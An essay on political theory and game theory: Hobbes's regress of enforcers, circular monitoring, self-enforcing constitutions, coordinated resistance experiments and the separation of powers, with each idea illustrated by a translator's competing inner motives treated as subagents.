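Step 7 rests on an argument in chapter 29, where Hobbes lists the doctrines that destroy states. One is the belief that the sovereign must obey the civil laws. Hobbes answers that the sovereign makes those laws, so if he is subject to them he is subject only to himself, which amounts to being free of them. To bind him, the laws need someone else who can judge whether he has broken them and punish him. But whoever has final power to judge and punish is sovereign, so this judge would be a new sovereign. If the laws bind her too, a third person must be able to punish her, and a fourth to punish the third, "and so continually without end". Either the series stops at someone whom nobody can punish, who is then an unlimited sovereign, or it never stops and no judgment is final.

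The first part of this argument also undermines precommitment, because a sovereign who makes a rule for himself can cancel it. Hobbes disliked such rules even when they were binding. His example is Athens, where the people had made it a capital offence to propose renewing the war for the island of Salamis. The statesman Solon wanted to propose it anyway, so he spread a rumour that he had gone mad, dressed and behaved like a madman, and put the proposal in verse to the crowd that gathered. Without this trick, Hobbes writes, the Athenians would have had an enemy permanently at their gates.

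### Who gives the sovereign power

The philosopher Jean Hampton thought that Hobbes's case for absolute power fails. In *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument*, a chapter of her book *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), she treats the fact that few readers finish *Leviathan* as convinced absolutists as a sign of this failure. That proves little by itself, but she also examined how a sovereign could come to exist. People who can't trust one another to keep contracts would seem unable to keep the contract that creates a sovereign. Her answer, as Zenzinger explains in *Critical Notice*, a review of the book, is that creating a sovereign is a different problem from the prisoner's dilemma.

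Suppose two people have to choose a ruler. Each would most like to rule, but would rather be ruled by the other than have no ruler. Once they settle on one of them, neither gains by holding out. A larger group could vote repeatedly, with people backing themselves at first and then switching to whoever looks likely to win. After the choice, each person does better to submit, whether or not others do, because anyone who resists faces the ruler and perhaps the others as well.

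The ruler then needs people to catch criminals, and everyone would rather leave that dangerous work to others. Hampton compares this with David Hume's example of neighbours who want to drain a boggy meadow. If the work takes two of three neighbours, each does better to help when he expects exactly one of the others to turn up, since otherwise the meadow stays wet. If he expects both or neither to turn up, he does better to stay at home. In a prisoner's dilemma, his best choice wouldn't depend on what the others did.

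Zenzinger doubts that this rescues Hobbes. Hampton attributes the original war to short-sighted people, who would be no better at repeated ballots than at keeping contracts. The far-sighted would therefore have to set up the sovereign and force the others to submit. But the better the far-sighted are at recognising one another, the more easily they can cooperate without a sovereign, unless the short-sighted outnumber them. In that case the far-sighted may be too few to force anybody. Whether or not Hampton's solution works, it requires the people who create a sovereign to coordinate before they have one.

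Subjects also keep some power to undo the sovereign they have created. Hobbes holds in chapter 14 that nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on his life, and points out that armed men escort criminals to prison even though the criminals consented to the law. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), Hampton argued that this right survives the founding of the state, so subjects can't give up all their rights to a master. Their ruler is more like an agent they have hired, with limited powers. If subjects give a ruler power by obeying together, they can remove it by refusing together. This is hard to do, because no sovereign coordinates the refusal and the ruler can easily punish anyone who refuses alone. Still, the ruler at the top of Hobbes's chain of enforcement depends on the subjects at the bottom, so the chain may loop back to them instead of ending with the ruler.

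### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz made such a loop explicit in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands that the guards they set over their wives could not be trusted either. If each guard must be watched by a new one, the husband needs infinitely many. Hurwicz then imagines three guards and a treasure. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so every guard is watched without adding a fourth.

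Hobbes's regress seems to rule this out because he treats the power to punish like height. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl, so any finite group without ties has a tallest member. But A might be able to punish B, B to punish C, and C to punish A, with nobody at the top. Hobbes also assumes that anyone who can punish the sovereign takes over the sovereign's whole position, but a court that can only fine ministers for taking bribes does not command the army.

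Hurwicz adds that the circle works if watching makes the guards honest. Whether it does depends on what the guards expect of one another. Suppose leisure watches work, health watches leisure, and work watches health. The offender gains 2 from a breach and loses 3 if penalised, and the watcher loses 1 by imposing the penalty. Ignoring a breach also counts as a breach. If work stays at the desk past six, leisure can lose 1 by penalising it, or do nothing and lose 3 when health penalises leisure. Leisure will penalise work if it expects health to act, and health has the same reason to act because work is watching it. Work would lose 3 to gain 2, so it stops at six.

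But if each expects the others to do nothing, giving up 1 to punish achieves nothing, so nobody punishes and everyone takes the 2. Both patterns are stable. A known last chance to punish would also ruin the arrangement, as a known last round does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The circle therefore replaces an endless supply of guards with an open-ended series of turns among three guards, which is much easier to arrange. Which of the two patterns prevails may depend on a focal point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) follows Hurwicz's general approach but proposes a different theory of enforcement that allows for the effects of focal points.

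Hurwicz thinks that real societies often escape the regress. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials, and those officials enforce the law on the voters, so the chain of enforcement is circular. He also points to "intervenors", people whose own standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to influence others. Hobbes had dismissed such people as too rare. Cohen is more hopeful. Hobbes's people care greatly about self-worth, and Cohen argues in *Getting past Hobbes* that a form of it could support a political order based on shared public norms instead of a commanding authority.

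Hurwicz also warns against assuming that every Nash equilibrium enforces itself. The usual argument covers only the moves the rules allow, but players in what he calls the "true game" can also make illegal ones. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. The translator's work subagent, for example, might keep to the letter of a circular agreement while persuading her that the plan had always said seven o'clock. Her leisure subagent would then have no breach to punish, and the calculation above would not apply.

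### Collusion, deadlock and delay

Circles have weaknesses that Hobbes would have recognised. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Adding another supervisor to such a chain only adds another person who takes a share. The scheme ended when higher judicial officials, who could advance their careers by exposing it, ran a sting.

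When three guards watch each other in a circle, one guard in any colluding pair is supposed to be watching the other. Suppose leisure ignores work's late evenings in return for late nights of its own. Only health is left to object, and work is the guard who watches health. The translator then works until ten, goes out until two and hardly sleeps.

Enforcers can block one another even when all of them are honest. Hobbes describes a government in which an assembly controls taxation, one man commands, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He writes that such a state sometimes fails to pass good laws and more often fails to raise the money it needs to act. He calls it three factions instead of one commonwealth. He compares it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side, with his own head, arms and stomach, and says the comparison would have been exact if a second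 had grown out of the other side.

The guards may also disagree about whether anyone has broken a rule. If leisure penalises work for a breach and work calls the penalty an abuse, health has to decide, but work can then challenge that decision too. A single judge would settle the dispute at the first hearing. Speed matters because the translator might still have time for a run after a wrong decision at six, but not after a fair one at nine.

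*Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government* offers a partial solution, arguing that divided systems, such as that of the United States, may escape Hobbes's dilemma if they are "determinately rule-governed", and that the power to enforce must follow the authority to decide. The translator's rules might give work the final say before six, leisure until eleven and health after that. Each decision would then be final, and no subagent would have the final say on everything. The rules would still need interpreting when a deadline fell at midnight, and the more often such cases came up, the more the arrangement would need a judge.

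Hobbes also replies, in chapter 18, to people who feared that an unlimited ruler would abuse his power. He says the worst a government does to people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war, and that rulers have no interest in weakening subjects on whose strength they depend. The comparison with civil war leaves out a circle that works tolerably well most of the time. The point about interests partly applies to the translator. A ruling work subagent would need her healthy enough to translate, but would have much less reason to care whether she saw her friends.

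### The last appetite

Applied to a single agent, Hobbes's argument supports having one ruling goal. Subagents can't trust one another's promises without penalties, and penalties require a part with power over the rest. No other part may check that one, so its preferences settle every conflict. Hobbes thought bees and ants could live together without such a power because their common good is the same as their private good and they lack the human skill of making evil look good. The translator's subagents are more like Hobbes's humans, because they compete for the same evening and one of them can pass off idling as research.

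Even so, the argument supports having a final decision-maker, but not necessarily one with a single ruling goal. Hobbes's sovereign may be an assembly that decides by majority, and its decisions may not fit one ranking of outcomes. A king's decisions may not either, for example if he prefers war one day and peace the next.

Hobbes's picture of the mind has no lasting ruler. In chapter 6, *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he describes deliberation as a series of appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing, which arise in turn until the person acts or decides that the act is impossible. The will is the last appetite or aversion before acting or refraining. Hobbes insists that it is an act, not a faculty, so no standing part of the mind does the willing. He rejects the older definition of the will as "rational appetite" because under it nobody could voluntarily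 act against reason. Animals also deliberate, so they have wills too. At six on Thursday the translator may want to run, dread the rain, think of her friends and want to finish the chapter. If the wish to finish comes last before she acts, it is her will, but at seven a different wish may come last.

Hobbes's psychology includes two things that might seem to act as a sovereign within a person, but neither is reliable. The first is the weighing of consequences, since a person who foresees more good than evil in an action will regard it as good overall. But "good" in chapter 6 means only what that person desires, and Hobbes holds that desires change as the body changes, so the person may judge the same consequences differently tomorrow. The second is the fear of death, which explains why the right of self-defence survives every contract. Yet Hobbes observes in chapter 15 that most people would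 rather risk their lives than go without revenge.

Hobbes could reply that a person needs no inner sovereign because her appetites share one body, which can only run or stay at the desk. That explains why the translator always ends up doing something, but not how she could keep to a plan. In a state, the law makes fear of punishment likely to be a citizen's last appetite before he acts. The friend who holds the translator's money can do the same for her runs. But any penalty for what she thinks about at dinner has to come from another of her aims, and in Hobbes's account of the mind, an aim has authority only while it comes last.

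## How limits on a ruler can enforce themselves

Subjects who can bring down a ruler by jointly refusing to obey can also limit his power without a second sovereign, if they reliably refuse whenever he oversteps. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. The problem is asymmetric because a ruler can wrong some citizens and keep the support of the rest.

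### One ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. In each round the ruler can respect both groups, wrong one of them or wrong both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. A group always gives up something to resist, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The table lists the payoffs for the ruler, A and B, in that order, from the version of the game that Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, took from Weingast's work.

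| | Neither resists | Only A resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruler respects both** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Ruler wrongs A** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Ruler wrongs both** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler wrongs someone, he seizes 6 from the victim, but half is wasted and only 3 is left. If he wrongs A alone, he keeps 2 and gives 1 to B.

Suppose they play only once and the ruler wrongs A. B gets 9 by standing by and 7 by helping, so it stands by. A can't win alone and would be worse off if it tried, so it doesn't resist. The ruler ends up with 8, instead of the 6 he would get by respecting both groups. He would get 12 by wronging both, but that is riskier, because each group would then get 7 if both resisted and 2 if neither did. They would therefore resist if each expected the other to.

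Repetition can change B's choice. Suppose both groups resist any wrong to either of them, and everyone expects that if one group ever stands by, the ruler will wrong both from then on and neither will resist. When the ruler wrongs A, B gets 7 now and 8 in each later round if it helps, or 9 now and 2 in each later round if it stands by. Helping gives B 2 less now but 6 more in each later round, so B does better by helping if the discount factor is above 1/4. The ruler would get nothing from a failed attempt, so he respects both groups and they never have to resist.

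Equally patient groups can also be stuck in a bad equilibrium. If the ruler wrongs A in every round and neither group ever resists, A gains nothing by resisting alone. B gains nothing by helping either, since its help wouldn't change what anyone did later.

An illustration with simpler numbers shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the translator's book is late and her work subagent has taken charge of her diary. She can make herself sit down at her desk when one other interest is pulling her away, but not when two are. On Tuesday work cancels her run. Leisure can join health in resisting, at a cost to itself of 1. If it doesn't, health won't help leisure in future, and work will take leisure's evenings too, which costs leisure 3 in every later round. Those losses are worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ), so helping pays if

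1 ≤ 3δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/4.

With a discount factor of 1/2, leisure gives up 1 to avoid losing 3. With a discount factor of 1/5, it would give up 1 to avoid losing 0.75, so it lets work cancel the run. Work can also use a bribe to raise the discount factor needed for leisure to help. If work offers a free Friday worth 1 for standing by on Tuesday, leisure gives up 2 in all by helping, so it helps only if its discount factor is at least 2/5.

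### What a written constitution adds

The groups have to resist the same acts, but they may disagree about which acts are wrong. Merchants who pay a new tax may see it as robbery, while everyone else sees it as ordinary government. If the merchants resist alone, they lose. A constitution can settle such questions in advance. If it forbids the ruler to tax without an assembly's consent, a landowner who will never pay the tax can still see that the assembly didn't consent, and he knows that the merchants can see it too. The text gives each group reason to expect the other to resist this breach, even though it has no force of its own.

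The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in his 1989 essay *Why a Constitution?* that a constitution is more like a rule about which side of the road to drive on, and that it is a mistake to regard it as a contract. A contract usually needs a court to enforce it, because each side of the exchange may be tempted to take without giving. Drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, and even someone who would have preferred the left would be foolish to switch alone. Once people have organised their lives around a constitution, replacing it means getting everyone to switch together, so they may keep one that many of them dislike.

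The comparison with a driving convention fits the row of the table in which the ruler wrongs both groups, because each group needs only to be confident that the other will resist. It fits less well when he wrongs A and pays B. A driver gains nothing by breaking the convention, even briefly, but B gains for one round by not helping A. Even with a clear text, B will help A only if it has enough to lose in later rounds.

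The people who need to coordinate may be inside the government. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, study the administrators who carry out a ruler's orders. If everyone knows the gist of a human rights law, and knows that everyone else knows it, each administrator can better predict what colleagues will do when an order violates it. Publicising the law can therefore make a government more likely to comply, even if no court hears a case. Insiders may matter more than outsiders. In Desierto and Koyama's model in *The political power of civil society*, political actors erode the ruler's power directly by defecting to the opposition, while ordinary citizens can do so only indirectly.

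### England after 1688

Weingast applied his game to England's Glorious Revolution, and the events leading up to it resemble the game. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of local offices with the support of their rivals, the Tories. His brother James II, who succeeded him in 1685, then removed Tories who wouldn't back his plans to lift the legal restrictions on Catholics. In 1688 leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to bring an army to England, and James fled. Whigs and Tories still disagreed about a great deal, but the Bill of Rights of 1689 gave them a common list of things a king must not do, such as raising money, or keeping an army in peacetime, without Parliament's consent.

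North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the limits placed on the Crown after 1688 made it stronger. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, summarises their evidence. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend to them, and the Crown had once seized bullion that merchants stored in the Tower of London, so lenders charged kings higher interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects. Under the new limits, only Parliament could authorise taxes, and it represented commercial interests that wouldn't tolerate confiscation. Judges could keep their posts as long as they behaved well, so they could rule against both king and Parliament. Public borrowing rose enormously while interest rates fell. The French monarchy accepted no such limits, couldn't raise money for war on the same scale, and ended in bankruptcy and revolution.

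North and Weingast don't think repeated dealings alone would have kept kings honest. Lenders could threaten never to lend again, but a king who may lose his throne this year has little reason to care about his credit in ten years. A war, in effect, lowers the ruler's discount factor. The translator's work subagent may also give the future less weight in the last week before a deadline.

Their argument also explains why a ruler might welcome limits. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, reaches a similar conclusion about supporters instead of lenders. A leader who has won power is tempted not to pay the people who helped him win it. Supporters can foresee this, so a leader whom nobody can judge will attract only limited support. He can recruit more by organising his supporters into a court that could bring him down if he cheats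 one of them. Leisure refused to give up Sunday because work could take Monday too. By Myerson's reasoning, work would do better if leisure and health could jointly punish it for taking Monday.

Law raises a different objection to the English case. The settlement of 1688 moved unlimited power from the Crown to Parliament, which under English doctrine can make or repeal any law. Parliament can't bind itself any more than the old kings could. In 2005, Law gave the example that British courts would almost certainly accept a statute taking the country out of the European Union, whatever earlier statutes had promised. Britain has since left. Parliament kept its promises to lenders for other reasons, one being that it represented the sort of people who lent the money. The limits held because of what the parties stood to lose, which supports Weingast's general approach but counts against giving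 the legal text much of the credit.

*The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the important change was the earlier rise of capitalist farming, and denies that the revolution was a clever compromise between rival elites. On this account, capitalist farming produced landowners whose income didn't depend on royal favour, and who wanted equal rights under the law because they had little to gain from privileges. In Weingast's game, they would be a group B that the ruler can't easily buy. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since such landowners would still have had to act together, but they suggest different remedies. If the paper is right, a good list of breaches won't help groups whose income depends on the ruler. Comparing England with France can't show which explanation is correct, because the two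 countries differed in both respects.

### Why losers give up power

Elections raise the same problem in a sharper form, since a government that loses one has to hand over the army. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1991 that it may do so out of self-interest, because it might win next time and fighting is expensive. Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, puts the argument into a formula. Let p be a party's chance of winning an election, q its chance of winning a fight for permanent power, and α the share of everything worth having that a fight would destroy. The party accepts elections if

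p ≥ (1 − α) × q.

Suppose the rich would win a fight with probability 0.8, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the country's wealth. The rich then accept elections only if they expect to win at least 64 per cent of them, and the poor only if they expect to win at least 16 per cent. Both sides accept elections if the rich win between 64 and 84 per cent of the time, which rules out evenly matched elections. If fighting would destroy half the wealth, the range widens to between 40 and 90 per cent, which includes evenly matched elections.

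A constitution may also last longer if it limits how much the winner can threaten the loser's property or safety. Weingast and the political scientist Sonia Mittal propose this "limit condition", described in Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions*, because citizens who think a government threatens them in these ways will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. In *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, Mittal and Weingast (2013) judge that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on the issue of slavery, which later brought repeated crises. Most countries have done worse. In *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years.

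Fearon thinks Przeworski's argument doesn't explain why people hold elections. If the purpose of elections is to share power over time, a coin toss would work as well, and a weighted coin would work better because its odds could match each party's odds of winning a fight. Parties that dislike risk could divide the benefits of office without a contest.

Fearon's answer is that elections spread information. In each round of his model, a ruler shares part of a sum among many citizens and keeps the rest. If enough citizens protest, she loses power. Suppose first that everyone can see what everyone else receives, the sum is 100 and the discount factor is 0.8. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 once and then loses power, while keeping 20 in every round is worth 20 / (1 − 0.8) = 100. The citizens can therefore hold her to 20 a round but no lower, because below that she would do better to take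 everything. Each citizen's share must also be large enough to be worth defending. If protesting costs 4, a citizen who received less than 1 a round under the old arrangement won't join a protest to restore it.

If each citizen sees only his own share and nobody notices a very small protest, the ruler can cheat citizens one at a time. Fearon proves that under these conditions every equilibrium without protests leaves the citizens with nothing, however patient they are. Regular elections solve this problem. Everyone can see whether the ruler has held an election on the expected date, so if she cancels it, they all know to protest and know that the others know. Voting also combines what citizens have noticed privately. A ruler who loses steps down because staying would make the whole population protest. Falsifying part of the count is harder to deal with because citizens might not be sure that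 it had happened.

In the model, if a protest by some of the citizens is enough to remove the ruler, there are equilibria in which those citizens share the benefits and everyone else gets nothing. Fearon compares this with dictatorships that rely on a few groups, such as the army and large landowners. A self-enforcing limit protects people whose help others need and may not protect anyone else.

### Resistance in the laboratory

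Cason and Mui tested Weingast's game on students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Their analysis covers 522 people, who played for money in groups of one leader and two responders. The instructions didn't mention rulers or resistance; "Person 1" chose one of four squares of payoffs, and the other two each chose X or Y. Some participants met new partners in every round, while others kept the same partners for 8 rounds, for 50 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the treatments, the responders could first send each other a nonbinding message, which the leader couldn't see, saying whether they intended to resist. The table shows how often leaders wronged at least one responder after the first 20 rounds.

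| Partners | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New in every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% |
| Same until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% |

The last row is the closest to Weingast's theory. A seven in eight chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 1/4 that the good equilibrium requires, but without messages most groups didn't reach it. Leaders wronged somebody in almost nine rounds out of ten, not significantly less often than when partners changed every round.

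The responders did learn to deal with the crudest abuse. When leaders wronged both of them in the first ten rounds, they resisted together 69 per cent of the time. Leaders then switched to wronging one responder and paying the other, which accounted for 95.5 per cent of the wrongs after that.

Cason and Mui found that repetition helps less than Weingast had supposed, partly because it lets the leader take revenge. In 13 of the eight-round games, the leader wronged one responder in the first round and both responders resisted. In 10 of those 13, he next targeted the responder who had helped. A bystander who expects this, and doubts that the person she helps will help her in return, is safer not helping. To test this explanation, they shuffled the responders' labels after every round of some games so that the leader couldn't tell who had helped. Successful joint resistance rose from 8.4 to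 24.8 per cent.

Messages helped mainly when they came from the bystander. The victim and bystander resisted together less than 4 per cent of the time when only the victim announced an intention to resist, and 48 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the treatment, when both announced it. Conversation may work better still. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports that the rate of successful resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when responders could write freely instead of choosing between fixed messages. Cason and Mui also ran a version in which every player was a group of people, and found the same rates of wrongdoing and resistance as with individuals.

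Sessions varied widely around the averages. Among people who kept the same partners for 50 rounds and could send messages, leaders wronged somebody in 10 per cent of the later rounds in one session and 94 per cent in another. The rules and payoffs were identical, so the difference probably came largely from what people had come to expect of each other.

The players were students playing for perhaps 25 to 60 dollars. Responders could make a leader's attempt fail but couldn't remove him. Some of them also gave up money to stop a wrong to somebody else, even when their partners changed every round. The theory can account for that only by adding a dislike of seeing the leader get away with it. A subagent that cares only about its own aim has no such dislike, so subagents with the same payoffs might resist less often than the students did.

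### What subagents would need

Weingast's groups have to recognise a breach by the same test. "No work after six" gives the translator's health and leisure subagents a test they can both apply, whereas under "reasonable hours" the work subagent could persuade one of them that nothing had gone wrong. Whoever supplies the test doesn't need to be powerful. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe legal orders in which people punish wrongdoers by withdrawing their cooperation, with no central enforcer. To do this, they need a shared standard of right and wrong conduct.

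The other subagents also have to notice the breach. Parts of one mind can share a memory without all attending to the same thing. A few skipped runs may affect the translator's health long before they affect her enjoyment of an evening, so leisure may not notice anything wrong until work takes Friday too. In Fearon's terms, each subagent sees its own share. The translator could borrow his remedy by reviewing the past week every Sunday at five and recording the hours she gave to each interest. The record would combine the private signals. The fixed time would also help, because if work talked her out of the review, both of the other subagents could recognise the omission as a breach.

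Joint resistance is harder to arrange inside one head than in the laboratory. Cason and Mui's responders did best when they could exchange messages that the leader couldn't read. A work subagent that directs the translator's attention may notice any thought of joint rebellion and argue against it. It could then win over leisure with a free Friday before leisure allied with health. On the other hand, someone who can't face her desk in the morning often doesn't know whether she is tired or lonely. Work then can't tell which subagent to punish either, and hiding the helper's identity nearly tripled joint resistance in the laboratory.

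Finally, the subagents need something to withhold. Health has a strong position because the translator works badly without sleep. Leisure's position is weaker, but after a month without an evening off she may be unable to concentrate. Her friendships have less to withhold, since neglecting them for a year might not set the book back at all. Work could therefore keep a stable agreement with health and leisure that gave her regular sleep and a film on Fridays but no time with her friends.

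## Separation of powers as mutual restraint

Citizens who limit a ruler by joint resistance have to act together, at some risk, every time he oversteps. They can instead divide the ruler's powers among several offices, so that one office can block another as part of its normal work. James Madison gave this design its best-known defence early in 1788, in *Federalist* 47 to 51, five of the newspaper essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the proposed American constitution.

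### Means and motives

Critics complained that the constitution mixed powers it should have separated, for example by giving the president a share in making laws. Madison agreed that combining powers could be dangerous. He calls the accumulation of all powers in the same hands the definition of tyranny, even if the holders are elected, in a passage of *Federalist* 47 quoted at the start of *The separation of powers* (Brennan and Hamlin, 2009). But he thought separate branches could still share some powers. According to *The Classic Concept*, he took the French philosopher Montesquieu to object only when whoever holds the whole of one power also holds the whole of another. An office needs some share in another's power to check it. For instance, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house.

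Madison didn't expect written boundaries between branches to hold by themselves. *Federalist* 48 describes how the legislatures of Virginia and Pennsylvania had taken over the work of executives and courts despite their state constitutions. *Federalist* 49 argues that asking the public to settle each dispute wouldn't help much, because legislators were numerous and well known and would usually dominate any convention. Pennsylvania had also tried periodic review by a Council of Censors, which sat in 1783 and 1784. *Federalist* 50 reports that the council's leading members had served in the branches they were judging, and that it was split into two hostile parties throughout.

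Madison argues in *Federalist 51* that the internal structure of government must give the people in each office both the constitutional means to resist the others and personal motives for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he writes. A president who wants to be powerful will veto bills that would weaken the presidency, so the public need not rely on his virtue. For the same reason, the members of one office should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another or setting their pay. Madison makes an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon ends their dependence on whoever chose them. A laboratory experiment offers some support for his general rule. *Transparency, wages, and the separation of powers* (Azfar and Nelson, 2007) found that law enforcement officers worked harder at exposing corruption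 when voters elected them directly than when they were appointed.

The offices need not be equally strong. Madison thought the legislature would always predominate in a republic, so he wanted to divide it into two houses with different methods of election. He thought the executive was weaker and needed a veto, but he had doubts about an absolute one, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

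### What a second body changes

None of this shows how much the public gains from a second office. As in Fearon's model, voters have to leave an official enough that he gains nothing by taking everything and losing power. Suppose a country has one official, who can seize 100 from the treasury and values keeping office at 70. If elections are the only restraint, voters have to let him take 30. If he values office only for what he can take in later rounds, these numbers imply a discount factor of 0.7, since 30 in every later round is then worth 70 today.

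Requiring a second official to sign every payment may not reduce what officials take. Suppose the two split everything equally, and office is again worth only its future takes. If voters tolerate a total take of 30, each official gets 15 now and expects 35 later. That equals the 50 each would get if they seized the treasury together, so voters still have to tolerate 30. The take falls only if the officials' interests conflict. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) argue that checks and balances help voters by creating a conflict of interest between executive and legislature while requiring both to agree on policy.

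Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, borrow the device and reduce it to two steps. The executive sets a ceiling on the total that officials may take, and the legislature then decides who gets it. The legislature does best by keeping the whole sum. The executive foresees this and dislikes seeing the legislature enrich itself, so it sets the ceiling at zero. This result doesn't depend on the size of the treasury or on the next election.

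The legislature would promise the executive half, so that with a ceiling of 100 each would get 50. But once the executive has set the ceiling, the legislature does better by keeping all 100, so the executive has no reason to believe the promise. The translator's work subagent had the same problem when it promised the leisure subagent a free Monday. The lack of trust left both of the translator's subagents worse off, but here it protects the public from a deal made at the public's expense.

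Officials who deal with each other every year may overcome this problem. Suppose they can hide the arrangement from voters, and the executive will never trust the legislature again if it cheats. The legislature can get 50 a year by sharing or 100 once by cheating, so a discount factor of 1/2 is enough to sustain the conspiracy. Patience helps people keep corrupt agreements as well as honest ones. *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the 1997 paper, therefore requires appointment rules that prevent the two bodies from colluding.

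Acemoglu's *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (2022) works through a related model by the same three economists that also includes elections. Each of three districts has one legislator, and its voters re-elect him only if he gives them enough. In a simple legislature, a randomly chosen member proposes taxes and spending together and needs one other vote. With separated powers, one member proposes the tax rate, and after the vote on it, a different member proposes how to spend the money. The table gives the results Acemoglu's formulas imply for a total national income of 100 and a discount factor of 0.7.

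| | Simple legislature | Separated powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxes** | 100 | 52 |
| **Legislators' own take** | 39 | 20 |
| **Public goods and payments to districts** | 61 | 32 |
| **Income citizens keep** | 0 | 48 |

The member who proposes taxes will share in the legislators' take only if the spender picks her as a partner, which happens half the time, so high taxes tempt her less. Her voters don't want high taxes either, because another district's member will hand out the proceeds. The voters can therefore insist on a much lower rate. But public goods, already too scarce in the simple legislature, can become even scarcer. The benefit also depends on deciding taxes and spending separately. In Acemoglu's model of parliamentary government, where they form a single package, the take goes back up to 39.

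Even the simple legislature takes more than the 30 a lone official would get. Any two members can form a majority, but together they can expect only two-thirds of what the legislature takes in future, so they have less to lose than a lone official if they seize everything now. Acemoglu calls the models "fiddly" and suspects that technical details may matter as much as institutions. I put more trust in the reason taxes fall than in the figures.

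### When division makes things worse

Voters do worse with two bodies than with one if each can draw on the treasury without the other's consent. Suppose either body can empty it before the other acts, and keeping office is worth 70 to each. Voters then have to leave 30 to each body, or 60 in all. Persson, Roland and Tabellini call this a "common pool" problem and hold that separation can help voters only if it is avoided.

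Brennan and Hamlin (1994), in *A Revisionist View of the Separation of Powers*, make a broader objection. They model voters, a legislature and an executive, and show that dividing government by function can work systematically against voters. They conclude that liberals should presume against such a division. Economists' standard example of two monopolies in a chain shows how such harm can arise. Suppose 100 people want a permit and value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. A single corrupt office that wants as much money as possible charges 50. Half the applicants pay, and the office collects 2,500. If applicants instead need stamps from two separate offices, the first does best to charge 50, and the second then adds 25. Only a quarter of the applicants pay the combined 75, so fewer people get permits, each at a higher price, and the two offices together collect only 1,875.

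Each office in that example controls one step, as does the executive that sets the ceiling on takes. But an office that can charge for its approval ignores the applicants its fee drives away from the other office. The executive can't charge for setting the ceiling unless the legislature finds a way to pay it.

More reviewers can also mean less careful review. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes a model in which several bodies with vetoes rely on one another to read legislation closely, so that sometimes nobody does, and the results are worse than a single chamber's. Suppose each reviewer loses 4 points if a bad bill passes and 1 point for reading it. A lone reviewer always reads it. If two reviewers decide independently, the stable pattern is for each to skip it a quarter of the time, because a one in four chance of losing 4 points is equivalent to losing 1 point by reading.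 Both skip it one time in sixteen. With three reviewers, each skips it half the time, and all three skip it one time in eight. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance who has to read what.

Checks may also make officials cheaper to bribe. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, argue that when checks limit what an official can take from office, the official will accept a smaller bribe from a rich lobby. A poor majority may then prefer an unchecked president who takes a great deal but is too expensive for the rich to buy. Forteza and Pereyra think this explains some left-wing presidents in Latin America better than it explains the popular free-market reformers of the 1990s, such as Carlos Menem in Argentina. The elites supported many of those reforms, so they had no reason to pay anyone to stop them.

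### Veto players and deadlock

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In his theory, adding a veto player never makes change easier, but how much harder it makes change depends on what the new player wants.

Suppose the translator works seven evenings a week. Her work subagent wants five and her health subagent wants two, and each prefers numbers closer to its own ideal. Both would accept a cut to four, five or six. If leisure, which wants three, also gets a veto, the options stay the same, because leisure would accept any cut that work and health both accept. But if her fear of missing the deadline gets a veto and its ideal is six, the only possible change is a cut to six. If she had started at four evenings, work and health alone would have been deadlocked, since work would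 accept only more and health only fewer.

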